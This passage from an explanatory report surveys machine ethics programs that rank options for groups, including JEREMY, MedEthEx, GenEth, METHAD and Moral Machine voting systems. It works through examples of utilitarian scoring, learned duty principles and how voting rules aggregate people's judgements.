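# Machine ethics systems that rank options for groups, and how people should use their output

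## What is a machine ethics system for groups, and what jobs can it be given?

Some computer programs take a choice that people face, score the options by a moral standard, and return a verdict or a ranking. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University created one as an app. The user estimates how much a planned course of action would affect the people with a stake in it in terms of utility, rights, justice, the common good and virtue, then ranks these five criteria by their relevance to the case. The app computes a score from the answers and uses it to advise the user whether to keep or change the plan. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, list the app among early programs that aimed to help people reason rather than give them a solution, though an app that ends with a score and advice doesn't quite fit that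 description.

Programs of this kind are called machine ethics systems, after machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes the field as concerned with how machines' behaviour affects their human users and other machines. Much of the field is about how a robot or a car should itself behave, but this report covers only programs that compare options for a group of people. An option is a course of action that the program compares, a score is the number it gives an option, and a weight is how much one consideration, or one person's interest, counts in that number.

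A machine ethics system contains moral premises and uses them to reach its decisions. The philosopher James Moor calls this kind of system an "explicit" ethical agent, and most researchers use his distinctions between it and three other classes. Machines in the first class only have an ethical impact, such as an assembly-line robot that puts someone out of a job. "Implicit" ethical agents, such as autopilots, are designed to be safe, but their software contains no moral premises. Full ethical agents can make moral judgements and justify them, and at present only humans qualify. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for explicit systems that someone had built, or had at least described in enough detail to build, and by 2020 they had found 49 papers on 48 machines.

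### Three tasks under one word

"Group" can mean different things. For example, a hospital board in a bad winter must choose between cancelling planned operations and sending patients to another hospital two hours away. The group here is everyone the choice affects. A program that ranks these options needs estimates of how each one would turn out for each person. It does not need their opinions, and a single board still makes the choice.

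Suppose the board asks the whole town which plan is right. Now the group is a body of judges, many of whom have nothing at stake, and the program needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's interests or judgements into one ranking. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) describe collective decision making as a process in which agents express preferences over a shared set of outcomes and a rule picks the option that best satisfies them. They warn that preferences alone may produce an outcome that follows no ethical principle, so they would make some principles constraints that the combined preferences cannot override.

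The options a system ranks can also be people, such as three patients who need the last intensive-care bed. The system scores each patient, and only the top-ranked patient gets the bed. The United Kingdom's formula for ranking patients for a donated liver does this job, although its makers did not present it as machine ethics.

Researchers draw these lines in different places. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) separates individual from collective decision frameworks, and counts a framework as collective when several agents decide together. By that definition, a program that helps one official weigh the welfare of a million people is not collective. A program can also combine tasks, as when it learns from the public's judgements which patients to treat first. But success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. The hospital could hold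 a fair vote on its plans without measuring how much each would harm patients, or add up those harms accurately without anyone having agreed to bear them.

### How much power the program gets

Whatever its task, someone has to settle what the program's output is allowed to do. Aviation has faced this question for decades. SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, carries an article that rejects the plain choice between human and computer in favour of a scale of "levels of automation". At the bottom the computer offers no help. Further up it suggests ways of doing the task, then puts them in order, then recommends one, then carries out its recommendation if the human approves. A similar scale for moral questions has five roles, from the least power to the most:

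1. The program asks questions. Lara and Deckers argue for a "Socratic" assistant of this sort. The user proposes an answer, the program probes its facts, concepts and logic, and the user has the final word as well as the first.
2. The program reports considerations. SIROCCO, which Bruce McLaren built for engineering ethics, retrieved earlier cases and professional principles that bore on a new case, and left the argument to its reader.
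3. The program recommends. It ranks the options or names the best, and nothing happens until a person acts. The Markkula app works this way. So would a system that Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen have proposed, in which the user ranks a list of values and the program returns the decision that fits them.
4. The program decides unless someone overrides it. An override is a person's decision to depart from the program's ranking.
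5. The program decides. A driverless car that must choose within a fraction of a second where to steer leaves no time for any other arrangement.

A program recommends if its ranking has no effect until a person acts on it, and decides if its ranking takes effect without anyone's further judgement. A program whose ranking people can override is still deciding, because the ranking goes through if everyone is too busy to respond.

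The right to override the machine can also mean little in practice. Lara and Deckers imagine a system in which people could disobey the machine's moral instructions, but a political authority would punish them for it. They class both this and direct control of behaviour through a brain implant as "exhaustive enhancement", their term for leaving moral decisions entirely to machines. That seems right, since few people would disobey if they knew they would be punished.

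Some jobs that matter to groups are hard to rank by how much power they give the system. *Decision support for ethical problem solving* proposes a decision aid for both groups and individuals, with four roles: adviser, group facilitator, interaction coach and forecaster. A facilitator or coach works on the discussion rather than the options, and could probably sway a committee without ranking anything.

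A program's role depends more on the arrangement around it than on its code. The experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) relies on this. For each of several tasks, participants chose which AI adviser, if any, they would consult, and separately which, if any, they would let act on their behalf. The tasks included splitting $1,000 across causes, choosing which candidates move forward and removing borderline posts. Participants made both choices without seeing any adviser's answer, so they were granting power to an adviser rather than approving a particular answer.

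### The moral ideas inside the programs

The early programs drew on a few well-known theories, of which utilitarianism is the easiest to turn into software. Programmers started with hedonistic act utilitarianism, which says that the right action is the available one that will probably bring the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone's pleasure equally. For each action, one estimates each person's pleasure and displeasure, subtracts the displeasure from the pleasure, and adds up the results. The action with the largest total is right, and actions that tie for the largest total are equally right.

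In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) thought that a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person can, because it calculates strictly where people guess, can be designed to be impartial, and can consider every option. This assumes that the machine has the data a person would need, which is a large assumption. They also objected to the theory itself, because its arithmetic can favour killing one person to save five, which most ethicists count against it.

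W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought that no single principle could cover moral life. He listed seven prima facie duties, meaning duties that bind a person unless a stronger one outweighs them in the case at hand:

- fidelity, or keeping one's promises
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing good
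- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm
- self-improvement

Ross offered only intuition for resolving conflicts between duties, and Anderson and Armen's team complained that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. A fixed order of priority would remove the vagueness but make the top duty absolute. Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher on the team, made this her main objection to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in the published conversation *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021).

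For medicine, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed the principles of respect for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. The last three overlap with Ross's list. Respect for autonomy reflects a move away from the assumption that the doctor knows best. A patient's decision is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and the likely consequences, is free of outside pressure, and is free enough of inner distortions such as pain or a passing fear. MedEthEx, an early program for medical dilemmas, used all of these principles except justice, because it dealt only with single patients who refuse treatment. A program for groups can hardly omit justice, which concerns how benefits and burdens are shared.

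### Ordering options and measuring the gaps between them

A ranking can rest on ordinal or cardinal scores. An ordinal score only puts options in order, so scoring three plans 3, 2 and 1 gives the same information as scoring them 90, 2 and 1. A cardinal score also measures how much better one option is than another. The only changes that preserve this information are to the unit and the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes replace every score *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. If the gap between the first plan and the second is twice the gap between the second and the third, it stays twice as large.

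The order of the options is often enough for one person choosing alone, but in a group, using scores instead of order can change the winner. Suppose three residents score two plans. Two of them give plan A a 6 and plan B a 5, and the third gives A a 1 and B a 9. A wins a majority vote two to one, but B wins on total score, 19 to 13. If the third resident's 9 drops to a 2, she still prefers B, but A now wins on total score, 13 to 12. Adding scores therefore makes sense only if they measure how much each person stands to gain or lose, in the same unit for everyone. Utilitarian arithmetic depends on this strong assumption about other people's lives.

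Greene and colleagues describe formats for both kinds of preference. "Soft constraints" record degrees of satisfaction, while "CP-nets" record comparisons that hold under a condition, such as preferring to drive slowly rather than fast on a country road. The early programs differ in the same way. JEREMY, a utilitarian program, adds up numbers, while MedEthEx only identifies one action as preferable to another. But scores of 8.2 and 7.9 look the same on a screen whether they measure how much better one option is or only show which option ranks higher.

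### From moral arithmetic to language models

The idea of calculating right and wrong is older than the computer. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, wrote of "moral arithmetic" in the late eighteenth century. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) asked what top-level instructions a free-ranging robot should have, and began with Asimov's laws.

Working programs soon followed. Machine Ethics, the project page of Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, dates JEREMY to 2004 and MedEthEx to 2006, with a symposium on machine ethics in between. According to Michael Anderson, most people at the turn of the century still considered the idea science fiction. The team built advisers first because the public would accept an adviser more readily than a machine that acted by itself, and because users could supply the facts of each case. Ethicists also disagree about some dilemmas, and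 an adviser can leave those decisions to the user. Declining to rank the options in this way is called abstention.

JEREMY took its standard from a theory, and MedEthEx learned its standard from cases on which ethicists agreed. From about 2016, researchers began to use the public's judgements instead. The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked visitors to choose between outcomes when a driverless car malfunctions and someone will be harmed. Asking people to judge sample cases so that a program can learn their moral preferences is called elicitation. Yu and colleagues put the number of participants at 3 million. They report that most favoured saving more lives, but that people were keener on cars that sacrifice their passengers for others than for themselves. By 2018 other researchers had used the answers to build a voting-based system. The founders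 of the field moved in the same direction, and their project page lists work on public opinion in policy decisions from 2020. Lara and Deckers point out that moral judgements on the website varied between cultures, so the combined result depends on whose judgements are included.

Language models let anyone who could type a question get a moral verdict. Delphi was an early model built for this. When a writer for the magazine Nautilus entered "capital punishment", Delphi labeled it discretionary. It labeled fecal transplants, an effective medical treatment, disgusting. Delphi's makers had warned that nobody should use it for moral advice.

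People now take such advice from general-purpose chatbots anyway. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes some where a model judged users' spending, dating and career choices, over about ten to more than 200 exchanges. Users asked whether what they were doing was okay and often adopted the model's verdict as their own standard. These were private choices, but a committee can ask the same chatbots about its options. Researchers have also begun to assess models for such work. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) treats them as candidates for the role of "artificial moral assistant" and distinguishes assistants that judge in people's place from those that help people deliberate.

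General-purpose language models fit the older definitions poorly. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey, describes its field as giving machines moral behaviour through ethical theories and rules for them to follow. A user who distrusts JEREMY's ranking can redo the sum by hand, but a language model has no such formula for weighing options. Its verdicts come from training on vast amounts of text and on people's ratings of its answers. In the 2021 conversation, Michael Anderson objected that such systems develop from unvetted data in a way nobody can inspect, and he doubted that anyone could guarantee their ethical behaviour.

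## How does a program calculate which option is best for everyone affected?

JEREMY, the utilitarian program from 2004, compares actions using two rough estimates for each person affected. The user types in a possible action and the name of someone it affects, then estimates how much that person would enjoy or dislike the action, on a five-step scale from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable". The user also estimates whether that reaction is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. Anderson and colleagues coded the five steps as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Once the user has done this for every person and every action, JEREMY multiplies each person's two numbers, adds up the products for each action, and shows the action with the highest total.

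Suppose a care home with six residents must choose between late music and quiet games for an evening. The staff think the music would very likely please five residents somewhat and very likely displease the sixth a great deal. They think the games would please all six somewhat, but they are less sure of this, so they enter it as "somewhat likely".

| Option | Residents | Pleasure | Likelihood | Points |
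|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late music | five | 1 | 0.8 | 5 × 1 × 0.8 = 4.0 |
| Late music | one | −2 | 0.8 | −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 |
| Quiet games | six | 1 | 0.5 | 6 × 1 × 0.5 = 3.0 |

The music scores 4.0 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the games score 3.0, so JEREMY picks the games.

One resident's strong dislike of the music subtracts 1.6 points, the same amount that two residents' mild enjoyment adds. The programmers set this weighting when they made "very" worth twice as much as "somewhat". Nobody in the home agreed to it, and different numbers could change which option wins.

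The staff also supply all the information the program uses. If they forget a resident, the program leaves that person out of its calculation. They enter one estimate per person for each action, so they can't record that the music might delight someone but might also upset them. JEREMY also has no separate input for how long a feeling would last, so a miserable hour and a miserable month both get −2 unless the user gives the hour a milder score. Anderson and Anderson (2011) note in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* that Bentham's arithmetic would probably need a scale that covers duration as well as intensity.

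### Why its makers moved on from the total

Anderson and colleagues objected mainly to utilitarianism, the theory behind the design, so better inputs would not have solved the problem. They wanted a theory that never contradicts itself, gives an answer in every dilemma, is practical to follow, and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought utilitarianism met every requirement except the last, because it can justify violating one person's rights if the total gain is large enough. John Stuart Mill tried to show that justice is part of utility, but most ethicists remain unconvinced.

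The care home example shows this problem. If the games evening is not available, the choice is between late music and no event. The music scores 2.4 and holding no event scores 0, so JEREMY recommends the music. But the home may have promised the sixth resident quiet nights when she moved in. The program has no field for a promise, and every extra resident who mildly enjoys the music helps outweigh her objection to it.

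A utilitarian could reply that the scale is too short, and that real suffering should score −50 rather than −2. That would protect the sixth resident in a home of six, but a large enough group of mildly pleased people would still outweigh her.

Anderson and colleagues still considered, as utilitarians do, how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects, but they combined these into one estimate of how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. This is a real drawback for group decisions, because a duty score that stops at 2 can hardly reflect the difference between affecting five residents and affecting fifty, whereas JEREMY's total grows with every person the user enters.

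### MedEthEx and its four cases

MedEthEx, the program they built next, handles one dilemma, in which a patient who is competent to decide has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both actions on three duties. Nonmaleficence and beneficence range from −2, a serious violation, to +2, the fullest satisfaction. Respect for autonomy has only three possible values: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that is.

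The program learned from four cases:

| The patient refuses | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
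| Safe surgery on a growth that has ruined his social life, because he is depressed | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Each number is the right action's score minus the other action's score. In the antibiotic case, accepting the patient's refusal scores much worse on harm and benefit but is still right because the decision is fully the patient's own.

From these cases the program has to learn when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. It uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for general rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. The four cases are the positive examples. Swapping the two actions in each case produces four negative ones. The program found that one action supersedes another if its lead over the other meets at least one of these conditions (a negative lead means that it is behind):

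- at least 3 on autonomy
- at least −1 on nonmaleficence, −3 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy
- at least 1 on nonmaleficence and −2 on autonomy
- at least 3 on beneficence and −2 on autonomy

Under this principle, the health worker should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. Anderson and colleagues were pleased that nobody had written the principle into the program, and that it fits Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good.

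The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit, and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. After training on four of them, the program got the other 14 right. However, the finished rule sorts the 18 cases into four groups, and the training set has exactly one case from each, so a random four would probably have taught the program less. The right answers came from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist, so the program is right when it agrees with them.

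### Why not just give each duty a weight?

A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results, much as JEREMY adds up results across people. Anderson and colleagues rejected this design because they did not know in advance how the duties related to one another and thought linear weights could not express the relationship.

Their own training cases support them. Call the weights *n* for nonmaleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal ranks higher only if 3*a* is greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, so *n* + *b* must be less than three-quarters of *a*. In the chemotherapy case, trying again ranks higher only if 2*n* + 2*b* is greater than 2*a*, so *n* + *b* must be greater than *a*. No set of positive weights can meet both conditions.

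The scale is part of the problem, though. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. But someone would have to know to choose 10, and with the learned rule nobody has to guess that number.

### GenEth finds the duties too

MedEthEx's designers specified which duties mattered and how finely to score them. GenEth, a later program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, starts with no duties or preset scoring scale, and with a principle that rates all actions as equally good. It builds the rest through dialogue with an ethicist. In *GENETH*, the Andersons tested it on a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the system must either notify an overseer or leave the matter alone.

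In the ethicist's first case, the patient will come to harm without the medicine, so notifying is right. The ethicist names harm as the relevant feature, and GenEth infers a duty to minimise it. In the next case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. Because the right action does not provide this benefit, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the program switches to a duty to maximise benefit. The right action now does worse than notifying on the only duty involved. GenEth treats this as a contradiction and prompts the ethicist for another relevant feature, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

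In a third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and notifying is right again. This case has the same scores so far as the previous one but the opposite answer. GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. The program then produces a principle that gives the same answers as the earlier one. When the Andersons added a patient who does not respond at all, the ethicist named a fourth feature, interaction with the patient, in response to another contradiction.

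The ethicist makes every moral judgement in this exchange, and the program finds inconsistencies in them. A committee could use this help even if it did not want a ranking. Suppose it closed one day centre because few people used it but kept open another with just as few visitors. A program like GenEth would require the members to change one of the decisions or name a difference between the two cases.

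GenEth is also meant to rank options. Anderson and Anderson describe the learned relation as transitive (if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A is preferable to C), so a program could use it to sort a whole list of actions. But the principle they print does not guarantee a clear order outside the dilemma it came from. Under that principle, a lead of 1 on avoiding harm is enough to make an action preferable, and so is a lead of 3 on benefit. If one option leads by 1 on avoiding harm and another leads by 4 on benefit, each is preferable to the other. This conflict doesn't arise in the reminder dilemma, because harm and benefit both count in favour of notifying. A council comparing ten budgets would run into it quickly. The Andersons list dilemmas with more actions, and with less symmetry between them, as future work.

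### METHAD and the hospital ethics committee

MedEthEx covered only one of the many kinds of dilemma that hospital ethics committees see. METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor, was an attempt to cover more of them. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) thought that logical rules would become long and convoluted once many factors interacted. They also thought that deep neural networks, which learn from huge numbers of examples, would need far more cases than anyone had and would not show how they reached their answers. The team chose a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which people assign a meaning to every node.

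METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes represent facts about the case, such as whether the patient has reached the age of majority. Others represent beneficence, nonmaleficence and autonomy, and one represents the recommendation. The user answers questions on 20 points, including how likely the treatment is to lengthen the patient's life, how it might affect their quality of life, how much risk they will accept, and how well any written instructions fit the situation. At each step, the program updates every node by multiplying the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, then adding the results. An S-shaped function converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The program repeats these steps until the values settle. A final recommendation value of 0 means strongly against the treatment, 1 means strongly for it, and 0.5 or above counts as approval.

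A genetic algorithm set the weights. It started with random sets, kept the ones that produced answers closest to the ethicists', and combined them into a new generation, with an occasional random change. The ethicists' answers came from 69 cases in published collections. Where a collection gave no answer, the team's ethicists decided what a committee would most likely have said.

METHAD had particular trouble when competent patients refused treatment that would greatly benefit them, a kind of case that fixed weights also fail to handle. Its output was too high by 0.3 to 0.6, so it leaned towards treating people against their will. Most of the training cases with large benefits and few side effects had ended in treatment, and the map did not reflect that autonomy can override both. The team added variations of cases in which autonomy decided the outcome. In a worked example from the published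 version, the output first rises sharply because of the medical benefits, then falls below 0.5 because of the patient's capacity to decide.

Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, using three different splits and ten models for each. It agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the unseen cases. The 75%, about 17 cases out of 23, is the figure that matters. Agreement on unseen cases was 92% for patients refusing treatment, 60% for futile treatment, and 27% for mental health, which had only three cases in all. The team gives no figure for a simpler rule, such as always doing what a competent patient wants, so it is hard to tell how much the map itself contributed.

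The cut-off also makes "agreement" a crude measure. An output of 0.45 counts as wrong if the ethicists said 0.6, while 0.55 counts as right if they said 1. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) calls the 0.5 threshold arbitrary. She grants that users can see which factors drove a recommendation, but notes that METHAD leaves terms such as "autonomy" and "patient best interest" poorly defined. Readers can therefore interpret a display differently when it shows autonomy as the deciding factor.

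### The missing principle

Meier and colleagues deliberately left justice out of METHAD because they did not want to build one country's assumptions into a pilot study. Beauchamp and Childress's principle of justice does not settle what counts as a fair share of a health system's resources. Libertarians, communitarians, egalitarians and utilitarians give different answers, and so do countries. Britain's National Health Service relies heavily on quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long a treatment extends life with how good that life is, while American health care has traditionally left people to protect their own health. National guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic also differed widely. The researchers add that even with an agreed theory, there would be many ways to calculate fairness.

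That is a reasonable decision for a program that advises on one patient at a time, and the team argues that fair distribution seldom matters in such cases. But suppose three patients need the last intensive-care bed and each would benefit greatly. METHAD could recommend treating all three, and the user would still have to choose. Comparing the three outputs wouldn't help much, because each one measures how strongly the case favours treating that patient over not treating them, not how strong that patient's claim is compared with the others'.

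MedEthEx also leaves out justice, although its makers hoped to add it later and see how far bioethicists agreed about it. A hospital could add a node for cost or fairness to METHAD's map, since the design allows such changes. It would then need training cases with agreed answers, but justice was left out because agreement was lacking. Of these programs, only JEREMY calculates a total for everyone affected, and it treats fairness as nothing more than counting each person's pleasure equally.

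### What came after

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) describes a system designed to protect the most important values while still adding up scores. It sorts values into layers. Each action scores 1 on a value it promotes, 0 on a value it leaves alone and −1 on a value it goes against. In one version, the program adds up the scores in the top layer and moves down a layer only if there is a tie.

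Badea's example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from Carla, who is also diabetic, without asking her. If only Hal's life is in the top layer, taking the insulin ranks first. If both lives are in the top layer, each action scores 0 there, because it helps one person and endangers the other. Property, in the layer below, then breaks the tie in favor of leaving the insulin.

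In the care home, if the top layer included "nobody is greatly distressed", the program would rule out the late music before counting anyone's enjoyment. But even a tiny difference in a higher layer outweighs any number of gains in lower ones, which is the same problem that absolute duties have. Someone also has to decide what goes in each layer, and for Hal that decision determines the answer.

These programs are now mostly of historical interest. MedEthEx's adviser never got past an early prototype, although the Andersons used its principle to guide a robot. The project website by Meier, Hein and colleagues, *METHAD*, lists more than two dozen published commentaries on that program, but the team presented it only as a proof of concept and suggested training students as one possible use. Researchers still propose new fuzzy cognitive maps. *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for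 medical diagnosis* (Zakaria, 2026) describes one that lets experts correct the weights as the map learns from data.

The systems that followed, built on the public's judgements or on language models, can produce an answer even where ethicists disagree.

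## How can a program combine many people's moral judgements?

When ethicists disagree, a program can ask many people to judge and then combine their answers. Greene and colleagues looked to voting theory for a method, because economists, political theorists and mathematicians have long studied how a group should choose from its members' rankings. They noted that voting theory fits the problem imperfectly, because an election usually has many voters and a few named candidates, while a program may face more options than it has voters, and each option is a combination of features. Nobody can rank every possible combination in advance, so the program has to predict what people would think of options they have never seen.

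Greene and colleagues also asked how a moral principle should enter the process. The program could treat it as the preferences of one extra "dummy" voter, but then enough real voters could outvote it. That is a good reason to use constraints, which they also proposed, for the most basic principles. The program could override softer principles when a bad act would still lead to a good result overall. When outcomes are uncertain, it would cap the risk of breaking a basic principle. These were all proposals, without a working system.

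### From 18 million answers to one set of weights

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built from people's answers on the Moral Machine website. In each session, a visitor sees 13 dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed, and chooses which of two groups should die in each. Each option has 22 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of 20 kinds of character, including pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The team used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person.

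Collecting these judgements is the first of four steps. The second is to learn a model of each voter. The model gives every feature a weight, multiplies an option's features by their weights, and adds up the results to get a score. People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the model also adds random noise to each score. The probability that a voter prefers option *x* to option *z* is then

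Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*)

where Φ uses a bell curve to turn the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 58%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%. The program chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers as probable as possible.

The third step merges the 1.3 million models into one by averaging their weights, because there is no time to run them all when a car's brakes have failed. The fourth step applies a voting rule to the options in a new dilemma, which in this system means picking the option with the highest score under the averaged weights. The team meant this step only for cases where every technical solution has failed and the law does not settle the matter.

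Suppose three voters must choose between sparing two adults and sparing one child:

| Voter | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for two adults | Score for one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The merged model spares the child, although two of the three voters lean towards the adults. Averaging the weights gives the same winner as adding up the voters' scores, so the method is closer to JEREMY's total than to a majority vote. The model also assumes the same amount of noise in everyone's answers, so a voter whose answers follow a strict pattern gets larger weights than one who wavers. The third voter's greater influence may therefore reflect more consistent answers rather than stronger feelings.

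Noothigattu and colleagues tested the merging step on 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the merged model's choice with the winner when they sampled rankings from the individual models and applied the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. This shows that averaging loses little, but not that the individual models are right. The team could not check those models in the same way because nobody knows what all the voters would have chosen in the new dilemmas. In a simulation with 20 voters, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons per voter raised this to 92.4%. The real voters had made about 14 comparisons each. Later researchers improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution,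 which lets each model draw on everybody's answers.

### When voting rules agree and when they don't

Because of a property they call swap-dominance, the team did not have to defend one voting rule against the others. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B swapped. If A swap-dominates B, any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking, will not pick B without also picking A. In the merged model, an option with a higher score swap-dominates every option with a lower one, so nearly all the familiar rules pick the top-scoring option as the winner or as tied for first.

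Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extended this result to two weaker kinds of dominance in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*. They think it helps designers, who can justify a decision by citing the good properties of every rule that would have produced it. But the rules agree only because the merged model has already removed disagreements between people that would have made the rules produce different decisions, which weakens this justification.

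Real rankings can be much less tidy. Suppose nine residents rank three plans for their hospital:

- Four rank A over B over C.
- Three rank C over B over A.
- Two rank B over C over A.

| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: the most first places wins | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| Runoff between the top two | C 5, A 4 | C |
| Borda count: 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |

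Each plan wins under one of the rules. Plurality counts only first places, so it makes no difference that five of the nine residents put A last. The runoff eliminates B at the start, although B would beat A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 in head-to-head votes. B does well under the Borda count because no resident put it last. None of the three plans swap-dominates another, so Noothigattu and colleagues' result doesn't help to choose between them. A program could use the same rules to combine the verdicts of moral theories instead of people, and its designers would face the same choice between rules.

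Majority votes between pairs of plans don't always produce an overall winner. If one resident ranks A over B over C, a second B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these conditions: it works for every combination of rankings, it puts X above Y whenever everyone does, its order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two, and no single person always gets their way. The Borda count fails the third condition. A and C tie at 8 points among the nine residents, but without plan B, C beats A by 5 to 4, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

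Arrow's theorem means that a group combining rankings has to give up at least one of these conditions. It does not show that all rules are equally bad or that a group can never choose fairly. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, when the group's rankings always follow a sufficiently regular pattern, or when the rule uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. Noothigattu and colleagues' system avoids the theorem because its merged model produces only regular patterns and because it averages scores. Averaging requires the assumption that a given score means the same thing for every voter.

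### Food donations and donated kidneys

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Each donation could go to any of hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries. Choosing one involves a trade-off between equity and efficiency, because the closest pantry may not be the one that needs the food most. Each participant built a model of their own views, and the program used these models to vote on the participants' behalf.

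The voters were a few dozen people from donor and recipient organisations, volunteers and the nonprofit's own staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and their models predicted roughly 90% of such answers correctly, according to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project. Lee and colleagues found that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that taking part in the design made the procedure fairer. These voters knew the service and gave about seven times as many answers as the average Moral Machine visitor, so their models probably deserve more trust.

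*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018; longer version 2020) used public judgements more cautiously. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the plan that matches the most patients, and sometimes several plans tie. Freedman's team used the public's moral judgements only to break these ties, so those judgements could never reduce the number of patients matched. In the 2018 version, 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared eight simplified types of patient. The program learned a weight for each type, added up the weights of the matched patients in each tied plan, and picked the plan with the highest total.

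Noothigattu and colleagues think the main flaw is that the weights measure how often people prefer one patient to another, rather than how strongly. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as large, even if they all think the difference is slight. This can change which plan wins when the program adds the weights. Suppose one plan matches a patient of weight 9 and two of weight 1, and another matches three patients of weight 3. The first plan wins by 11 to 9. If the true values of patients with weights 9, 3 and 1 were 1.2, 1.1 and 1, the patients would be in the same order, but the second plan would win by 3.3 to 3.2.

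### Are people's answers good enough to learn from?

All these systems assume that people have moral preferences of a fairly simple form and that their answers reveal them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, tested this by interviewing 20 members of the American public. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys, then chose between pairs of patients and explained their reasons.

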